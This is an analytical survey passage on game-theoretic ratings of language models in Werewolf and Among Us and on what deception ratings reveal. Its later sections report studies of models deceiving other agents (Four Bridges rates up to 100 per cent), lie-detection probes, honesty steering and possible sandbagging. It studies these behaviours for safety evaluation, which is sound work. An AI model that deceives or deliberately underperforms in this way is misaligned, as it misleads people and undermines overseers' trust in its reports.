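The game between the two choosers has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of possibly random choices where neither chooser can do better by changing only its own. Here the test chooser picks arithmetic 40 per cent of the time and translation 60 per cent, and the model chooser picks A 20 per cent of the time. If the test chooser picked arithmetic more often, the model chooser would gain by always picking A. Each model's rating is its expected score against the equilibrium mix of tests, and both models score 56. If the translation test is duplicated, the two copies share the 60 per cent and the ratings stay at 56.

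When a game has several equilibria, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability most evenly over the options. They call the method Nash averaging.

One drawback is that the test chooser looks for the hardest tests. If both models scored 0 on a faulty test, it would pick that test every time and the models would get equal ratings. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider this unsatisfying in *Deviation Ratings*, because the purpose is to compare models.

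### Two models and a test

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore use three choosers. One picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model. The king earns up to one point when its model gives the better answer, and the rebel loses the same amount. The prompt chooser earns the size of the difference, whichever model wins, so it is rewarded for picking prompts that separate the two models.

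A model's rating is how much more the king chooser would earn by always sending that model than it earns at the equilibrium. No player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so no rating can be above zero. Always sending a model rated 0 would earn the chooser as much as its equilibrium choice, and always sending one rated −0.1 would earn it a tenth of a point less per comparison.

With three choosers, the game is no longer purely a contest between two sides, and it can have many equilibria that give different ratings. Liu and colleagues compare this to driving on the left or on the right, which are both equilibria, with no rule in the definition of equilibrium for choosing between them.

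They also use a wider class of equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator draws a whole combination, such as a prompt and two models, from a distribution that everyone knows. It tells each chooser only its own part, and no chooser can gain by disobeying. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each chooser must decide whether to opt out before hearing its part, so the condition is weaker. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the choosers act independently. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and exactly one always has maximum entropy.

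But maximum entropy brings back the problem of copies. If a chooser has two options, A and B, the most even spread gives each half the probability. If B comes in three copies, the copies together get three quarters. Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with affinity entropy, which measures how similar two options are by comparing their payoffs against everything the other choosers might do. Options with identical payoffs then share the probability that a single option would get.

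They tested this on 500 prompts and 17 language models from 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging every pair of answers. They then added up to 500 redundant prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top-ranked model, did badly. With 250 of them, its Elo rank had already dropped well below first. Under both of their equilibrium methods, all the ranks stayed the same, with Gemini 1.5 Pro first. The ranks changed when they repeated the calculation with ordinary entropy.

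The experiment shows what the method is for, but the judge was also a contestant, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as objective. The guarantee covers only exact copies. With near-copies, they found that the ranks changed gradually.

They also simulated developers who keep submitting whichever model tops the ranking. The models specialised in the skills that the first prompts happened to over-represent when Elo set the ranking, but improved across skills when equilibrium ratings did.

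### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues rate options without choosing an equilibrium. For any distribution over combinations, an option's deviation gain is what its chooser would gain by always playing that option. Their procedure looks for the distribution that minimises the largest deviation gain. The options with that gain receive it as their rating, and the procedure holds their gains at that value. It then minimises the largest gain among the remaining options, and repeats until every option has a rating.

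Several distributions may solve the problem, but they all give the same ratings. Copies have no effect because a copy has the same deviation gain as the original, and repeating a number in a list does not change the maximum. Each round is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to Livebench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place because each was especially good at a different task. They argue that when no model is best at everything, grouping the strong ones is more honest than ordering them. If one model is at least as good as another on every task, the method never rates it lower. However, a four-way tie doesn't help readers who need a single winner.

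### Game Arena's version

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapted Liu's method to Werewolf by replacing the prompts with roles. They start with a table of win rates that has one row for each of the eight models and one column for each of the four roles. The entry for Claude Opus 4.5 as seer is the share of its games as seer that the village won.

The role chooser picks a role r, and two model choosers pick models a and b. With v for the win rate in the table, the payoffs are

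model chooser A: v(a, r) − v(b, r)

model chooser B: v(b, r) − v(a, r)

role chooser: the size of the difference, |v(a, r) − v(b, r)|

The two models in this game never play in the same Werewolf match. The payoffs compare their records in the same role, as the substitution effect does, but the role weights come from the game instead of from the analyst.

Before solving the game, the researchers adjust the table for noise. They treat each win rate as a normal distribution and replace the difference between two models' win rates with the probability that a draw from the first exceeds a draw from the second. When the data for a role are noisy, this probability is close to one half, so the role chooser has less reason to pick that role.

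The printed formula does not do this. It sets the standard deviation to √(v(1 − v)), which is the spread of a single game's result and does not change with the number of games. The uncertainty in a win rate is the standard error, which is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games. The table compares the two for a model that wins 50 per cent of its games in a role and another that wins 40 per cent.

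| Games per model in the role | Probability with the single-game spread | Probability with the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 7,900 | 0.56 | above 0.99 |

The researchers appear to have used the single-game spread. If they had used the standard error, GPT-5 mini would lose to the best models with a probability near 1 in every role, and its rating would be −50 per cent or lower, rather than the published −6.78 per cent.

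With win rates between 30 and 70 per cent, the single-game spread barely varies, so the adjustment shrinks every difference by nearly the same factor. This does little harm, but the adjustment does not account for the number of games, which is about 3,900 per model for the seer role and four times that for the plain villager role. It also means that a rating of −6.78 per cent does not correspond to a gap of 6.78 points in games won. A ten-point gap in win rates raises the probability to only about 5.7 points above one half. Using the standard error instead would cause a different problem at this scale, since gaps of three points and twenty points would both count as near-certain wins.

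The researchers then solve for the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium. They rejected a Nash equilibrium because it might settle on the one role that separates the models most, making the ratings depend on the noise in that role alone. Each model's rating is its expected payoff against a role and a rival drawn from the equilibrium, minus what the chooser earns there. They name Google DeepMind's *polarix* as the code, a public library whose introductory example solves a game of the same form.

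### Two models, four answers

Suppose there are two models, X and Y, and two roles. X wins 50 per cent of its games as a werewolf and 55 per cent on the village side, while Y wins 40 and 60 per cent. Three seats in four are village seats, so with random dealing Y has the higher average win rate, 55 per cent to X's 53.75.

In the evaluation game, suppose the role chooser picks werewolf and both model choosers pick X. Either model chooser would lose ten points by switching to Y. The role chooser earns nothing and would still earn nothing if it switched roles, because two copies of X do equally well in any role. So (werewolf, X, X) is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, (village, Y, Y) is also an equilibrium, since a model chooser that switched to X would lose five points. X is ahead of Y at the first equilibrium and behind at the second.

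The ranking therefore depends on the selection rule. The table gives the ratings in points of win rate and omits the noise adjustment because it shrinks both gaps by the same factor.

| Rule | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (werewolf, X, X) | 0 | −10 |
| Equilibrium (village, Y, Y) | −5 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium | 0 | −2.0 |
| Deviation rating | −1.7 | −1.7 |

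Game Arena's maximum entropy rule ranks X first, which reverses the order given by the seat average. The rule mixes both roles and all the pairings that the equilibrium conditions allow. Deviation ratings produce a tie, as in the Livebench example, because each model is better in one role.

Liu and colleagues anticipated the problem of the king and rebel being the same model. In their game, the rebel chooser loses a full point for picking the same model as the king, which rules out (werewolf, X, X) and (village, Y, Y) as equilibria. In the only remaining equilibrium without random choices, the role chooser picks werewolf, X is king and Y is rebel. X then leads by ten points because the two models differ more as werewolves than as villagers. Game Arena's printed payoffs have no such penalty.

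The toy case also confirms Liu's argument about copies. Adding an identical copy of Y, with the win rates unchanged, raises Y's maximum-entropy rating from −2.0 to −1.5. Adding a copy of X instead lowers it to −2.4. The deviation ratings don't change in either case.

### The leaderboard

Kelly's announcement ranked the eight Werewolf models by this equilibrium rating. The table gives both the ratings that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published and the Elo ratings given earlier. The last column shows each model's range of ranks under the Ranked Pairs voting method in 95 per cent of the researchers' bootstrap samples.

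| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% interval | Elo | Ranked Pairs rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01 to 0.21 | 151 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05 | 124 | 2 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52 | 122 | 2 to 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64 | 110 | 3 to 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01 | 96 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41 | 50 | 6 to 7 |
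| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39 | 39 | 6 to 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63 | 0 | 8 |

The first rating is very slightly above zero, although the documentation of *polarix* gives zero as the maximum possible rating. A rating above zero cannot happen at an exact equilibrium, so the solver most likely stopped at an approximate one.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consider the equilibrium rating better than Elo and OpenSkill at telling the top models apart. The published intervals don't support this for Elo. Each rating has non-overlapping intervals for three of the seven pairs of neighbours in the table. Elo separates the two Gemini models by a wider margin and is better at separating Grok 4 from GPT-5 mini, while the equilibrium rating is better at separating Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

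The top models' intervals are narrow partly because of the ceiling. A model that is nearly always in the equilibrium has a rating near zero in every bootstrap sample, whatever its exact win rates. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's interval is a tenth as wide as GPT-5 mini's, although both models played thousands of games in each role.

The ceiling also prevents comparisons between dates. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported in April that GPT-5.4 had taken first place on the Werewolf leaderboard with a rating of 0.00078, or 0.08 per cent, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at −0.38 per cent. GPT-5.4's rating is almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro Preview's in the table above, but this doesn't show that the two models are equally strong, because whichever model leads its pool will be rated close to zero.

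### Why the methods agree

The equilibrium rating, Elo and two voting methods rank the eight models in the same order, and OpenSkill's order is similar. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The voting methods treat each pairwise victory as a ballot for the winner over the loser. Copeland's method gives a model one point for each rival it beat more often than it lost to, and half a point for each tie. Ranked Pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, also uses the margins of victory. *p-orderings* (2025) explains how it handles a cycle. If A beats B by 30 games, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 10, the method discards C's win over A because it has the smallest margin, and ranks the models A, B, C.

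The full Werewolf records contain no cycles. Without cycles or ties, only one order agrees with every pairwise result, so both voting methods must return it. Copeland scores then run from 7 to 0, as they did here. Elo uses the same pairwise victories. The methods could have disagreed in small samples, but the cycles there were noise and disappeared with more games.

The equilibrium rating uses a different summary of the games, the win rates by role, so its agreement means a little more. But in this tournament it is probably close to an average over roles. According to the Substitution Index, Gemini 3 Pro Preview improves a team in every role. If it also has the highest win rate in every column of the table, neither model chooser has a reason to choose another model. With the same model on both sides, the role chooser gains nothing from any role, so maximum entropy gives each of the four roles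 a weight of one quarter.

Each model's rating is its average gap to Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the four roles. Three of the four roles belong to the village, so the village side counts for three quarters and the werewolf side for one quarter, as with random dealing. The weights differ only within the village, where the seer and the doctor each count for a quarter instead of an eighth, and the plain villagers for a quarter instead of a half. The method is therefore bound to rank models in nearly the same order as raw win rates.

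The published breakdown by role doesn't fit this account perfectly. The researchers describe Gemini 3 Flash Preview as making positive contributions in both minority and majority roles, which would be impossible if its sibling model were alone in the equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium that keeps some weight on several models would explain both this and the rating above zero. Either way, a pool with one model ahead in every role can't show whether the equilibrium method ranks models better than an average does. A pool of specialists like X and Y would test that.

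Even weighting also means that duplicating a role can change the ranking. Suppose model P is 12 points behind the leader as a werewolf and 2 points behind in each of the three village roles, while Q is 1 point behind as a werewolf and 5 behind in each village role. Q leads, with an average gap of 4.0 to P's 4.5. If the organisers split the plain villager into two roles, say early and late speakers, and the gaps stay the same, P leads with an average gap of 4.0 to Q's 4.2. Affinity entropy or deviation ratings would prevent this. Liu and Marris both helped develop these methods, and Liu is also on the Game Arena team, so the team probably chose plain maximum entropy for convenience.

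### The pool is still in the table

Even a method that ignores copies protects only against copies in the finished table of win rates. In a tournament, a new copy also takes seats, which changes those win rates before anyone computes the equilibrium. Impostors X and Y, who swapped places in the earlier example when copies of a sceptical crew joined, would swap places here too.

Voting methods have the same weakness. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives the usual definition of independence of clones, that adding duplicates of a candidate does not change who wins, except that one duplicate may replace another. Ranked Pairs meets this condition, but Copeland's method does not. The condition assumes that voters' rankings of the other candidates stay fixed, whereas in Werewolf the duplicates play in the games and affect the others' results. Liu and colleagues add that voting rules do not correct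 for duplicate ballots, which in a tournament would be extra games with one kind of line-up.

Errors in the table carry over to the ratings. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, prove for a related two-chooser game that the equilibrium can move in proportion to the error in the payoffs. They study people's preferences between AI agents. Each person sees only a few agents, so they correct the payoffs for that selection before solving for the equilibrium. This can remove the bias caused by which comparisons were made, but it can't supply results against opponents that nobody entered.

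They also interpret the equilibrium as a set of winners, which includes every agent with positive probability in it. In a pool of specialists, X and Y would both be winners, but this interpretation wouldn't rank one above the other.

Removing the pool's influence from the table would require making the choice of opponents part of the game. This is easy when each team consists of copies of one model, as in Foaster's and SocialGym's tournaments. One chooser picks the werewolves' model to maximize their win rate, and the other picks the village's model to minimize it. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so the equilibrium value is unique and Nash averaging works as Balduzzi and colleagues intended.

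In the impostor example, X won 80 per cent of its games against gullible crews and 30 per cent against sceptical ones, while Y won 60 and 50 per cent. The crew chooser always picks a sceptical crew because it does better against either impostor. X's rating is therefore 30 and Y's is 50, however many copies of each crew are in the pool. The drawback is that gullible crews no longer count, so the ratings measure play against the strongest opposition rather than a typical opponent.

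Mixed teams make the table too large. With eight models, two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers, there are about 760,000 line-ups even if speaking order doesn't matter, or 24 for every game that Game Arena played. Any practical table has to average over most of the seats, and the organisers still choose which models fill them.

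## What a high rating in deceptive roles shows about deception

Every rating described so far is based on who won, whether it comes from Elo, TrueSkill or an equilibrium. A model with a high werewolf or impostor rating has often helped its side win in a role that involves hiding. Some researchers also treat such a rating as a measure of how well the model deceives. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso do this most directly by calling a model's impostor rating in Among Us its Deception Elo. They conclude from these ratings that newer models have become much better at deceiving than at catching deceivers.

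### Deception Elo and Detection Elo

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as deliberately saying something false, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, meant to mislead for advantage. An impostor who truthfully says that a player walked off alone, hoping to cast suspicion on them, deceives without lying. Their prompts explained the rules and each player's role but gave no examples of deceptive play.

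Players move between the rooms of a spaceship and pick actions from a list. Crewmates complete tasks, while impostors fake tasks, kill crewmates and travel through vents that only they can use. A reported body or an emergency call starts a meeting with three rounds of discussion and a vote. In one game, an impostor played by Llama 3.3 70B killed a crewmate, then decided to call a meeting itself to turn the others' attention to someone else.

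The researchers ran 2,054 games and filled the seven seats in each at random from 18 models that were popular in April 2025, ranging from OpenAI's o3 to the small Gemma 3 4B. Each model filled about 230 impostor seats and 570 crewmate seats on average.

Every rating starts at 1500. After each game, an impostor's rating changes by the usual Elo formula, with K = 32, as if the impostor had played a single opponent with the crew's average rating. The partner's rating does not affect this change. If impostors rated 1600 and 1400 together beat a crew that averages 1500, the first gains 11.5 points and the second 20.5. Crewmates get a Detection Elo in a similar way.

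Some of the 18 models had been trained with reinforcement learning on tasks, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. These are mostly "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The others had at most been trained with human feedback on their answers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the reasoning models had a higher Deception Elo than Detection Elo, relative to the average for each. Newer models also tended to have a higher Deception Elo, but not a higher Detection Elo.

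### How much of the gap comes from team size

Drawing the line through the averages was the right choice. Impostor and crewmate ratings have no common scale, because the gap between them partly reflects the game's balance. Measuring each model from the pool's average in each role removes that effect. Absolute rating levels are arbitrary, and for the same games, one of the paper's charts puts Deception Elo on an axis from 1500 to 1900 while another uses 1350 to 1650.

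The slope of the line is the weak point because one of five crewmates affects the result less than one of two impostors, and the update rule does not correct for this. In the earlier example, a model that was 120 points better in both roles appeared 60 points better as an impostor and 24 points better as a crewmate. On this chart it would lie 36 points above the line, although it is equally good in both roles. Any model that is better at everything will lie above a line with a slope of one, and any model that is worse at everything will lie below it.

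If models differed equally in both roles, their ratings would follow a line with a slope of 2.5. The chart spans about 300 points of Deception Elo and 150 points of Detection Elo, a ratio of two, below 2.5. The wider spread of the deception ratings therefore does not show that models differ more at deceiving.

Team size doesn't explain everything, though. If the reasoning models lead by 100 points as impostors, equal progress in both roles should put them about 40 points ahead as crewmates. With roughly half of the models in the reasoning group and half outside it, 2,054 games are enough to estimate the crewmate lead with a standard error of about seven points. A flat trend in Detection Elo would therefore be evidence that crewmate skill had lagged behind impostor skill. But the paper doesn't report the lead, and its chart of the two ratings leaves out the uncertainty intervals. The researchers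 have published summaries of all the games, so someone else could check by fitting ratings that account for team size.

The two groups differ in more than their training, since the models without task training include several small or older ones, such as Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude 3 Opus. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played both with and without extended thinking, but the paper does not analyse that pair separately.

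Golechha and Garriga-Alonso add evidence from 400 games between Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Phi-4. One model filled all the impostor seats and one filled all the crewmate seats, with 100 games for each of the four combinations. Llama did better as the impostors and Phi-4 as the crew. Team size can't distort this result, because each side consists of copies of a single model. But the games cover only two models, and each win rate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

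### What the two ratings include besides deception

Impostors can win without fooling anybody. They win if they kill enough crewmates or if the 50 steps run out first, so a model that plans its route well and kills when alone with a victim gains Deception Elo even if it is a poor liar. Crewmates can also win without identifying an impostor, by finishing their tasks. In the games the researchers used to study deceptive behaviour, 77 per cent of the actions were not speech. The ratings use only which side won, but the researchers also recorded how each of the 400 two-model games ended, so an analyst could separate wins by vote from wins by tasks or by the clock.

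Votes are a more direct measure of detection. In SocialGym's Werewolf games, where one model plays the whole village, He and colleagues counted how often villagers voted for a werewolf by day. GPT-5-mini did so 77 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for random voting. The four smallest models were not reliably better than chance, and Qwen3-1.7B voted for a werewolf only 16 per cent of the time. Detection improves with general ability across these models. Their ratings for each side also lean towards the deceiving side for some models and the detecting side for others, even within one game.

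Only the claim about impostors is supported. Reasoning models won more often in that role than the other models did against the same random mix of crewmates. It is still unclear whether they improved less as detectors.

### Winning without lying

A count of wins doesn't show how a model won, but its speeches might. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a similar text version of Among Us. They used 11 combinations of group size and number of impostors, with 100 games each, and Llama 3.2 played every seat. They then had Gemini sort the players' deceptive remarks into three types taken from communication research:

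| Type | Meaning | Share of remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | vague or noncommittal wording that misleads | 91.2% |
| Falsification | stating something false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | leaving out a relevant fact | 0.7% |
| Missing or unreadable | no usable text | 6.0% |

None of the types of deception this model used as an impostor predicted who won. The number of impostors mattered most, and crews that voted more players out won more often. The number of discussions and the length of the speeches made almost no difference.

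The 91 per cent figure needs caution because Milkowski and Weninger applied a scheme with no category for honest speech to crewmates as well as impostors. A crewmate who says they were near Storage but didn't see much may be telling the truth. Part of the figure probably reflects how vaguely Llama 3.2 talks in any role. Equivocation also rose with the number of players voted out. Milkowski and Weninger attribute this to social pressure, but a game with more votes has more meetings and therefore more speech of every kind. The study does support the narrower finding that outright false statements were rare.

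*MINDGAMES* similarly reports that several teams in the MindGames competition found their models reluctant to lie explicitly as mafia. The organisers attribute this to training on human feedback, which favours truthful answers. These are developers' impressions, and nobody measured the reluctance. The mafia was still the stronger role, and one agent won about nine in ten of its mafia games. A model can apparently win most of its games as a deceiver while avoiding direct lies, at least against villagers who reason badly.

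Some mafia agents instead leaked their private reasoning into their public messages, which revealed who their partners were. Teams fixed this with software that passes on only the part of the output meant for the other players. This would raise an agent's rating as mafia without making the underlying model any better at deception.

Games that require longer concealment may be harder for models. In Bauer's (2025) master's thesis, *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, language models played Secret Hitler, in which a hidden minority of fascists tries to get its policies enacted by governments that the players elect. The models played badly as fascists, often revealed hidden information by accident, and finished games about 40 per cent sooner than human players. Bauer takes the shorter games as a sign that the models could not keep up a deception. Asking the models to reason step by step or giving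 them a memory did not help, and fascist win rates fell by up to 23.2 per cent.

Bauer's result isn't directly comparable with the strong showing of reasoning models in Among Us, though the two seem to conflict. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared models that had learned to reason in training, while Bauer changed the prompts of models such as Llama 3.1 70B. The thesis also found that simple rule-based programs voted the same way as expert human players 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 59.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

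### Scoring lies and suspicions separately

A benchmark can also score each statement. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had each speaker in a game of Werewolf assess the honesty of its own statement, while all the other players judged how deceptive it was. The speakers' labels measure the production of deception and the other players' labels measure its detection, and neither depends on who won. Across 100 games and 7,230 statements, werewolves made deceptive statements in 31 per cent of their turns. Suspicion of them rose from about 52 per cent to over 60 per cent over the rounds, while suspicion of the villagers and the doctor settled near 45 per cent.

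The other detection scores are harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues report a precision of 71 to 73 per cent, which is how often a player was right when it called something deceptive, and an overall accuracy of about 52 per cent. These figures must rest on different judgements or different definitions of a correct answer. With that precision, false alarms are fewer than correct catches, so false alarms and missed deceptions together cannot outnumber the deceptive statements. Errors made up about 48 per cent of the judgements, so at least that share of the statements would have to be deceptive. But werewolves are the minority, and even they deceived in only 31 per cent of their turns.

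The production score also has a weakness, because it relies on a model admitting in private that it is deceiving. A model that misleads without recognising it, or that hides its deception from the organisers too, would look honest. Human annotators could check a sample of the labels.

### The inclination to deceive

Winning, lying and spotting lies are capabilities, meaning things a model can do when its role calls for them. Propensity is how often a model deceives when nothing tells it to. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso state that their game measures capability, not propensity. The rules of Werewolf and Among Us make deception part of the werewolf's or impostor's job, so how often a model deceives in those roles is weak evidence of its own inclination to deceive.

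*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that assigns nobody a deceptive role. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents who share one get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent, the informed agent, learns which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The informed agent can get the full 2 points by keeping quiet, or by warning the others and agreeing on who goes where.

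The researchers tested eight models, each as the informed agent in 49 runs, for 392 runs in all. Every model faced the same mixture of opponents, so the opponents can't explain differences between models. Three language models labelled each message without knowing the players' roles or the outcome, and fixed rules then turned the labels into a verdict on the informed agent. Human annotators checked 24 of the runs and agreed with the automated method on whether the behaviour was honest or deceptive 91 per cent of the time.

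The informed agent deceived the others in 73 per cent of runs. The rate was 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, 59 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 90 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models from the same company were not more honest. When Casey and colleagues also told every agent that one of them knew the death room, without naming it, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90 per cent to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100 per cent to 18, but Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived often. The number of runs with false statements rose from one to 42, and nearly all of these statements were denials of having the information.

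Results in this game are almost no guide to an agent's honesty. The informed agent ended up alone in a food room in 91 per cent of all runs, and this figure changed little whether or not it had deceived anyone. A rating computed from points would not have shown the difference between GPT-5.6 Terra, which named the death room outright in 78 per cent of its runs, and Claude Opus 5, which proposed the death room to another agent in 90 per cent of its runs.

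Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include saying nothing. Grok 4.6 reached a deception rate of 100 per cent mostly by staying silent or going along with a plan that put someone else in the death room, which it did in 69 per cent of its runs. The prompt told each agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. A model may have read this as permission to bluff. One sentence about the other players' knowledge changed most models' behaviour, which suggests that these rates describe how a model behaves in a particular situation more than a fixed trait.

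None of the eight models played in Game Arena's tournament or SocialGym's, so nobody yet knows whether models with high ratings in deceptive roles are also more inclined to deceive. There is some evidence that a model's inclination to deceive can change separately from its skill at deceiving. Casey and colleagues changed the internal activations of an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, along a direction associated with honesty. At the strongest setting, its rate of deception fell from 86 per cent to zero. The same technique had earlier suppressed deception by impostors in Among Us. A model could therefore have a low rating as an impostor because its training or setup makes it unwilling to deceive, rather than because it lacks the skill.

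Prompts can also change the rating a great deal. He et al. had GPT-5-mini play Werewolf against itself and gave written advice to one side. Its werewolves won 37 per cent of games without advice. They won 67 per cent with a strategy guide that the model had written after ten games against itself, and 18 per cent with a guide it had written from the rules alone. Each figure rests on 60 games, so the margin of error is about 12 points, far smaller than the spread between the figures. A model's rating as a werewolf reflects how it played with one prompt, and its best play may be much stronger.

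### Deception or general ability

If high ratings in hidden-role games came from a special talent for deception, they should be only loosely related to scores on ordinary reasoning tests. He et al. compared their ten models' ratings with six outside benchmarks, two of which test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. The table shows the rank correlations for the six hidden-role games together, with approximate 95 per cent intervals for a sample of ten in the last column.

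| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge and reasoning | 0.81 | 0.37 to 0.95 |
| GPQA | general knowledge and reasoning | 0.76 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| ToMBench | theory of mind | 0.90 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| FANToM | theory of mind | 0.87 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| ConfAIde | recognising when not to share private information | 0.09 | −0.57 to 0.68 |
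| PrivacyLens | recognising when not to share private information | 0.32 | −0.39 to 0.79 |

Ratings across all the competitive games show the same pattern, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.89 for reasoning and theory of mind and 0.17 to 0.28 for privacy.

With only ten models, the intervals are too wide to rule out a fairly strong link with privacy. The high correlations are more certain, but they may depend heavily on the choice of models. The ten range from an open model with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, and almost any test of skill would put the weakest near the bottom. Among models of similar strength, such as the top five at Game Arena, the correlations could be much lower. The ratings in the table also combine both sides of each game, so they reflect skill as a villager as well as a werewolf.

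Even so, the simplest interpretation is that a rating in these games mostly measures general ability. It is still relevant to deception, because a good deceiver has to keep track of what others believe, and theory-of-mind tests measure much the same thing. If success as a deceiver comes largely from general ability, more capable models are likely to be better deceivers, whether or not their developers trained them to deceive.

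Measures of particular behaviour can show weaknesses that an overall rating does not. In Chameleon and Spyfall, most players share a secret that they must not reveal to their opponent. He et al. measured how often each model kept it. Secret keeping in the two games correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM and at 0.76 and 0.65 with PrivacyLens, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with the general benchmarks. In Chameleon, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, the two strongest models overall, never gave away the secret word in their clues, but they named it in the later discussion in 70 and 96 per cent of their games, usually while explaining how the clues fitted it. A caught Chameleon guessed the word 63 per cent of the time when someone had named it, against 15 per cent when nobody had.

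### Games as evidence about safety

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that models eventually reach the top score on a fixed test, while a game has no preset ceiling because an impostor's opponents can improve along with it. The models also come up with their own deceptive strategies instead of following a list that the researchers wrote in advance. The rules decide the winner, so no human or AI judge, whom a persuasive model might also persuade, has to assess whether a deception succeeded.

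However, whether Deception Elo has a ceiling depends on the opponents. Once an impostor beats every available crew nearly every time, its rating can't distinguish it from a stronger impostor until better crewmates join the pool. New crewmates also shift the scale, so a model's Deception Elo could rise from one year to the next because the average crewmate had become easier to fool.

Hidden roles also provide labelled examples for testing lie detectors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on data from outside the game in which Phi-4 had to act honestly or dishonestly. They tested the probes on players' speeches in Among Us, without showing them the game prompt or the player's private reasoning. A randomly chosen impostor speech scored higher for deception than a randomly chosen crewmate speech about 98 per cent of the time.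 This is promising for monitoring, though the probes may partly detect how the model talks when it plays an impostor, which may differ from how it would mislead a user. Steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty either left the impostors' play unchanged or made them produce nonsense.

The main objection is that these games allow lying. Everyone knows that some players will lie, and no one is harmed by it. People who bluff at poker are not more likely to cheat their friends, and a model that plays a werewolf well may be honest with its users. Models have also read a lot about Among Us in training, including the advice that impostors should lie, so a convincing alibi may show familiarity with the game more than an ability to invent deceptions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that models probably know the game, but answer that it still stands in for situations in which an agent finds that deception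 would serve its goals. Renaming the roles and the killing would test how much a model's performance depends on familiarity.

Casey and colleagues removed the assigned role, but their game still has points. They acknowledge that a model may give less weight to the consequences of deceiving someone in a game than in real use. They also say that models may realise they are being tested, and they expect this to make deception rarer.

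A model that often wins as an impostor against strong crews can probably mislead other AI models over several rounds of conversation, at least when its role calls for it. It is unclear whether it could also mislead people, because Golechha and Garriga-Alonso have not yet tested their models against humans. A low rating, however, is weak evidence of inability. The model may have been reluctant to lie, as MindGames entrants reported, its prompt may have been poor, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call sandbagging. They suggest that training a model to win the game could expose hidden ability. A developer would need to do such training before using a low rating to rule out dangerous deceptive skill.
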